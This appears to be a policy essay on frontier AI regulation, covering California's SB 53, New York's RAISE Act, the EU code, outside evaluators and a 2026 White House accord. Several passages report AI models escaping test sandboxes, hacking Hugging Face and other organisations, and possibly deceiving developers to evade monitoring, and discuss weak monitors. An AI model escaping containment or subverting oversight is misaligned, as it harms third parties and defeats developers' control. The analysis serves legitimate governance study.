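*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, which give a more exact way to judge these arrangements. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. The work at Anthropic is far below the top level, because Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests and METR relied on records that the company supplied. This is adequate if Anthropic is honest and wants to find its own mistakes, but it would be much less useful for auditing a company with something to hide.

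Gyges is therefore right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but a check can also work by informing others. Without METR, nobody outside the company would have learned that its private estimate was closer to two than the public one suggested. Legislators, investors and Anthropic's trustees could use that information.

They lose this benefit if the company ends the arrangement. Publicity is the evaluators' only protection, and it works better against expulsion than against a series of small refusals. To address the small refusals, Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Its pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and its report will be an early test of whether OpenAI lets an evaluator publish such a list.

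## California's SB 53 and the European code: published frameworks become legal duties

A developer that voluntarily gives outside evaluators access can also end it, and for several years it could drop a published safety framework just as freely. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking their own frameworks. The European Union has gone further on some points, including outside evaluation. In both places the rules build on documents the companies had already written, and the companies still make many of the most important decisions.

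### The bill California rejected

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have needed annual outside audits and a way to shut their models down. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* adds that companies would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid a catastrophe and send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

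Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported SB 1047 about three months after *Science* published their request for mandatory safety cases and white-box audits. The bill required less than that, but its audits and legal liability were close to what they wanted. Other prominent researchers opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who thought it would harm academic and open-source work.

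Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the changes Anthropic requested, which included removing a planned regulator and limiting penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. Legislators accepted many of them. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

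OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

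Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. In his press release, summarised on the Longterm Wiki, he also defended SB 1047 by saying it asked companies to formalise safety tests they had already publicly committed to. That answers the complaint that the tests were unreasonable, but not OpenAI's worry about having to satisfy many different states.

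Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to very large models.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must:

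- publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
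- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their framework.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, publish a simpler report with each model, and be truthful about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's first policy set a much higher threshold.

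Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 spending works out to more than $1 million an hour. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to a legislative analysis posted by California Compute (2025). A lawsuit could still seriously damage a company's reputation.

SB 53 also gives whistleblowers special protection, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that other employees have some protection under an older law if they report that their employer has broken a rule. An ordinary engineer who sees a grave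 danger that breaks no rule is therefore the least protected. Employees with the special protection can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

### What the developer still decides

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. The law does not specify any threshold or safeguard, or require a halt clause. A company could comply by publishing and following a threshold for biological weapons so high that no model would reach it for years. It could also use no outside evaluators, provided it said so.

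Under SB 53, a company can change its framework without anyone's approval. It must publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, requiring the company to publish a new text by the day it takes effect. SB 53 makes companies' promises public and enforceable, but does little to make them specific or hard to withdraw.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" because companies themselves have reported growing biological and cyber risks. Both can be right if SB 53 is a first step, but the second argument becomes stronger the longer California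 relies on SB 53 alone.

### How company policies became law

The legislature modelled SB 53 on companies' voluntary policies and acknowledged this in the bill's findings, noting that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. It also found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, so the state needed mandatory, standardised reporting.

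The wording of California's legislation also moved closer to the companies' own. SB 1047 had required a "safety and security protocol", according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. SB 53 at first used similar language, but amendments changed these protocols to "frontier AI frameworks", according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The same amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The law's term "multiple-tiered thresholds" would fit Anthropic's safety levels or OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings.

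Academic experts also had a direct role. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included Li, one of SB 1047's critics. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version of SB 53 as building on that report. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), industry lobbying weakened the bill.

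GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The link to the scientists' requests is unusually clear in Europe, because Bengio was one of the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### Europe and New York

The European code explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to find another way to show the European Commission that it complies. New York's RAISE Act is very similar to SB 53, but its requirements for frameworks are more detailed and its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The table mostly follows Kodama and Chen.

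| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Thresholds and safeguards | The developer chooses | The developer chooses, but must give more detail | The developer chooses, subject to some minimum standards |
| Outside evaluation | The developer describes its approach | Broadly as in California | Required for a new model unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer |
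| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime including cyberattacks, loss of control | Broadly as in California | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

The code also has a halt clause. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves. They have less freedom on security, where they must at least protect their models against non-state outside attackers and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. An exclusion like the one Anthropic made for "sophisticated" insiders in May 2025 would be hard to reconcile with the code unless the company had other protections against such insiders.

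European requirements for outside evaluation are also more demanding than much of what companies do voluntarily. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. In some cases, it recommends giving them access to the model's activations and to a version with few safeguards. But the code's standards apply only "as appropriate", so companies and the European AI Office may argue about how much access evaluators need to a particular model.

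Europe can also impose much larger fines. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation.

### Why Anthropic has two documents

Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and a responsible scaling policy for its voluntary commitments, partly because the two cover different subjects. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the scaling policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, all of which SB 53 covers. If Anthropic had combined the documents, it would have had to treat experimental promises as legal duties.

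Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework makes a voluntary promise easier to change. Anthropic dropped its halt clause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. If that clause appeared only in the voluntary policy, SB 53's rules for changing a framework would not have applied. If it had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, but the law would have required the company to publish a justification, and Anthropic could have been fined for ignoring the clause while it was in force.

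SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy. It forbids misleading statements, in any document, about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could violate the law. The attorney general might also argue that the policy is part of the framework the law requires, since SB 53 defines a framework by its content rather than its title. No court has decided whether it is.

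OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. Anyone who accuses the company of breaking a promise now has to establish which document contains the promise and whether the law applies to it.

### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The first prominent allegation of a violation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

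OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

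OpenAI may have sincerely read its framework this way from the start. But when a company settles an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, it in effect changes its promise without following the procedure for changing its framework. As the Midas Project argued, it would have been better to clarify any unclear wording beforehand. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

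A second allegation followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's halt clause applies to models at the "Critical" level, and several experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought at least one of the models involved had reached it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but said OpenAI might have a defence, because the definition of "Critical" refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

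Johnston also observed that the models had worked independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer use the defence it had offered in February. This is a good argument about the newer models, but it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

### An incident California did not count

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. A state official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires all of the following:

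- The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The models had escaped during a hacking test, but nobody had designed the test to make them deceive OpenAI or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the second condition was arguably met. They were less sure about deception, because the models might have just used every available means to solve the task. The third condition was the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The European code requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, which seems to fit this kind of incident better.

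California would have learned little even from a mandatory report, which needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The public learned more from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but OpenAI set the limits of their investigation. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

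In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Hugging Face attack fits this description fairly closely. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California could reduce the burden on smaller companies by applying the new duties only to large developers.

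Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's audits might have revealed weak controls earlier, but only if the auditors had looked at how OpenAI tested unreleased models.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 has become public, nor has any European fine for breaking the AI Act's safety rules for general-purpose models. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

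The best-known investigations rely at least partly on older laws. Alabama is examining whether OpenAI violated its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also investigating the Hugging Face breach. He said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta also has influence through the security commitments he made OpenAI accept when he approved its restructuring.

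*Trust but Verify*, a November study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), is more hopeful about SB 53. It treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. By that standard, a year without fines does not necessarily mean the law has failed. The study notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws. But it also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development. Two of the study's contributors have since moved to Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services, so some of its advice may reach the people who have to apply it.

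The study also addresses which companies the law should cover. A threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as training methods improve, because a developer may build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

### Do these laws punish candour?

SB 53 gives companies a legal reason to keep their promises vague, because vague promises are hard to break. If two companies release models that fail the same test, only the one that had promised not to release such a model risks a fine for breaking its framework, even if the other was more careless.

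The law's wording makes this worse. Its good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so even an honest mistake about a detailed promise could lead to a penalty. OpenAI's defence in February also showed how useful an ambiguous sentence can be. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem. If a company must report the results of any risk assessment it does, but no minimum standard applies, it has a reason to do fewer assessments or make them less rigorous.

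The laws give companies only a limited incentive to write vaguer frameworks. The fines are small, and a company can change an unworkable promise before breaking it, as long as it explains why. A company that writes only generalities may also have trouble convincing customers, investors and European regulators that it takes the risks seriously. It is still unclear whether the laws have made frameworks vaguer, since companies were already using loose language and revising their promises before any of these laws took effect.

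Minimum standards would remove much of the advantage of being vague, because every large developer would have to give the same basic details. New York and the EU have taken some steps toward such standards. *The Frontier Act* (2026), Rep. Trahan's bill in the US Congress, would go further by having licensed outside bodies assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, so a company could be held accountable for promising too little as well as for breaking a promise.

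## The White House accord, and whether voluntary pledges delayed binding law

On 29 September 2026, while Trahan's bill and others were pending in Congress, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short voluntary agreement titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new term for AI.

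### Who signed, and what they promised

The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. No foreign developer signed the accord.

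The most detailed account of the text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
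2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking probably came more from recent accidents than from any statement by scientists. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic, for example, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems.

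All six companies had already published safety frameworks. The accord adds an auditor and a board committee, but none of its four layers sets a capability threshold or specifies when a company must stop.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

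A company that ignored the accord would still risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. If the president cared about the breach, that could be expensive for a company that sells to the government or needs export licences. Older laws may give the promises a little more force. A company that openly fails to hire an auditor breaks no law, but one that falsely claims to have working controls could violate consumer protection law or California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

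### The deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
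| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last deadline is less firm than the others. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then.

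Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its board committee can review compliance in January before the auditor reports anything.

### Is this the scrutiny scientists asked for?

The accord is a real concession to one of the scientists' requests, because every signatory now accepts that an outsider should examine its safety controls. This may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators, but it could matter more at xAI and Nvidia.

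But Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require audits, secure white-box access for the auditors, and decide whether a developer's safety case was good enough. Under the accord, the company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the board committee. The four layers do not specify what the auditor may see or publish.

The auditor's question is also narrower. Suppose a company designs a monitor to read 1 percent of what its AI agents do. If the monitor reliably does so, an auditor can truthfully report that it is "operating as intended", even though nobody is checking the other 99 percent. In a safety case, the developer would have to show that reading 1 percent was enough.

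Two weeks before the accord, Rubio-Licht (2026) also argued in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that evaluators need leverage, such as a rule that a company must fix or withhold a model that fails. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without measurement standards, a duty to fix faults and ways to tell others about failed checks. The accord includes a promise to fix problems, but each company's own board decides whether the company has kept it.

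### Two claims about voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary commitments often say that such commitments prepare the way for law. METR made this argument in 2023, hoping that regulators would draw on companies' tested practices and experienced staff. It also wrote of its policies, "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future".

The opposite claim is that such pledges forestall law, because they give governments a reason to wait and companies an argument against stricter rules. Some of METR's readers worried about this from the start, as did Karnofsky, even though he supported the policies. Despite METR's good intentions, a politician can use a voluntary policy as an excuse not to legislate.

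The two claims lead to different expectations:

| Where to look | If pledges advanced the law | If pledges forestalled it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers' reasons | They cite company practice as proof that rules are workable | They cite company practice as a reason to wait |
| Lobbying | Companies accept laws that resemble their policies | Companies offer their policies in place of laws |
| Timing | Laws follow once companies have tested the practices | Bills stall when companies make new pledges |
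| Wording | Laws borrow company practices and then raise the standard | Laws copy the companies' standards or exempt those that have made pledges |

Both can be true at once, since a pledge might help a weak law to pass while making a strong one less likely.

### California: an easier law to pass

California provides the best evidence that pledges advanced binding law. In SB 53, legislators cited the companies' frameworks as an established practice, borrowed their language and made them compulsory. They passed it two years after Anthropic published the first framework. Senator Wiener also used the companies' voluntary promises to argue for SB 1047, a stricter bill.

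The companies' main arguments against SB 1047 were about differing state laws and California's business climate, which are not the arguments the second claim predicts. Newsom also did not justify his veto by saying that companies were already doing enough.

Lobbying in 2025 fits the second claim better. That August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both were voluntary, so a company could have satisfied state law through a voluntary commitment made elsewhere. SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, still requires developers to publish and follow a framework.

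The wording of SB 53 gives some support to each side. METR had predicted that outsiders would "likely seek higher safety standards than developers have imposed on themselves", but California mostly made companies keep the standards they had chosen. Legislators might have passed something stronger without frameworks to copy, though the veto of SB 1047 suggests they might have ended up with no law. The frameworks probably helped California get a law sooner and made it easier to settle for a modest one.

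### Europe: the law came first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published its policy, so voluntary frameworks cannot be the reason the European Union regulates AI.

France, Germany and Italy did, however, make a serious attempt to replace some of the planned rules with self-regulation. In November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the most general AI models, initially without sanctions, Reuters reported. This is close to what the second claim predicts, although the three governments were also worried about holding back European developers. Their attempt failed, and the final Act sets binding duties for these models, backed by fines.

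The companies' frameworks became useful afterwards, when independent experts had to write a code explaining how developers could comply. The code has thresholds and a halt clause much like those in the frameworks, but it sets a higher standard for outside evaluation. In this respect Europe comes closest to what METR hoped for. Borrowing from the companies gave no one a reason to wait, because the duty to comply already existed.

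### Washington: a reason to wait, but not the only one

The first federal pledges did not obviously delay binding rules. Companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023, and that October Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. It ended because the presidency changed hands, and there is no sign that Trump revoked it because companies had safety frameworks.

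The 2026 accord is a better case for the second claim. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to legislation. He praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review, and promised that Congress would "further deliberate". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets this to mean that he considered the job done.

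Earlier on the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Under the bill, as Roll Call describes it, the board would set enforceable standards and see new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market launches in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

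Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to block the request. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that federal rules should also deal with the "patchwork of state laws". He did not argue that voluntary commitments made the bill unnecessary. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with senators from both parties.

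The timing also makes it hard to blame the accord for the deadlock. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump opposed regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". Johnson gave another explanation on 29 September, when, according to Duball, he said that technology had made the House's earlier work on AI policy obsolete and that agreement was hard to reach.

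Cruz's silence about the accord and Johnson's praise for it are imperfect evidence, because politicians' stated reasons are not always their real ones. But without the accord, Trump would still have opposed regulation and Cruz could still have blocked Warner's bill. The accord probably made inaction easier to defend without being its main cause.

Thom Tillis, another Republican senator, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the meeting. He thought the government should bring the companies together, find out which "self-imposed regs" they could work under, and perhaps develop a certification that could guide legislators. This is a politician's version of the first claim. The accord leaves room for either approach. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, as webindia123 reports, but they named no date or event that would prompt this. Amodei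 and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start.

Outside Congress, the libertarian Cato Institute published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), which welcomed the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

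### What the developers asked for in 2026

By the time of the accord, several companies were asking for mandatory testing, which is hard to explain if companies had adopted frameworks mainly to avoid regulation.

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate AI models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

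Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had not asked for this sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for stricter ones later. He now worries that governments are at least a year behind.

Amodei's argument for delay is about uncertainty and does not depend on Anthropic having a policy of its own, so it differs from the reason given in the second claim. Still, a company that believed its own safeguards were adequate could wait more comfortably than the scientists, who asked for mandatory audits and safety cases in May 2024. Their proposal would have addressed the same uncertainty by requiring developers to show that their systems were safe, so that legislators would not have to predict every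 danger.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. Elon Musk suggested that rival developers, including some in China, test one another's models.

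FINRA is stricter than the word "self-regulation" suggests. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, a government agency supervises FINRA, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business. An AI standards body without these features would be much closer to the White House accord.

OpenAI backed Trahan's Frontier Act, which has supporters in both parties and would require developers to admit outside evaluators. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, also found that OpenAI was the most supportive company in the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks. This is a considerable change from two years earlier, when it opposed SB 1047.

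Sceptics can reply that a company loses little by supporting a bill that Congress is unlikely to pass. The company may also prefer one moderate federal law to many state laws, some of them stricter. This matters in the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

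The draft looks weaker than Amodei's June essay in at least one respect, since the essay described private evaluators whom the government would authorise and inspect. The court requirement is easier to defend, because Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, which a judge could provide. Cruz also wanted a role for judges. But "imminent" is a difficult standard to meet for an unreleased model, and a government that had to wait until it was met might act too late.

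Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Depending on the new text, the bill could raise the standard in most of the country or lower it in California and New York. If the bill replaced a state's requirements with weaker ones, the company would have used a federal law, rather than a voluntary pledge, to prevent stricter rules.

### What happened in other industries

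Research on other industries suggests that voluntary programmes depend heavily on the threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, presents a model in which companies restrain themselves just enough that their critics no longer find it worth campaigning for a law. The paper's data on toxic emissions in the United States fitted this model. Companies cut emissions more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which made regulation a more serious threat.

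By this reasoning, forestalling a law is not always bad. If a voluntary programme achieves most of what the law would have done, everyone avoids a political fight. Problems arise when the threat of a law disappears and companies can relax. Trump's opposition to regulation weakens that threat in Washington, though California, Europe and private lawsuits still provide some pressure.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how pledges without penalties can fail. Chemical companies set it up in the 1980s after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American members with non-members and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. Companies with poor records could join to help their reputation without changing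 much.

The accord has only six members, all closely watched, so a company would find it harder to go unnoticed than a small chemical producer did. But it has the same basic weakness, because no one can penalise or expel a member that falls short.

### Content more than timing

In all three places, voluntary commitments seem to have influenced the content of laws more than their timing. California wrote the companies' frameworks into law, and Europe used them to fill in the details of an Act it had already passed. The US federal government has no comparable law, mainly because of the president's opposition and disagreement in Congress, both of which predate the accord.

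This conclusion is less certain for Washington than for California or Europe. Three years of frameworks and summits may have reduced the pressure on Congress in ways no politician would mention, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The accord is only two months old. If its signatories cite their new auditors when they next oppose a bill, or if legislators postpone a vote to see the auditors' results, there will be a much stronger case that the accord delayed binding law. Those results have no due date, so Congress could wait for them indefinitely.
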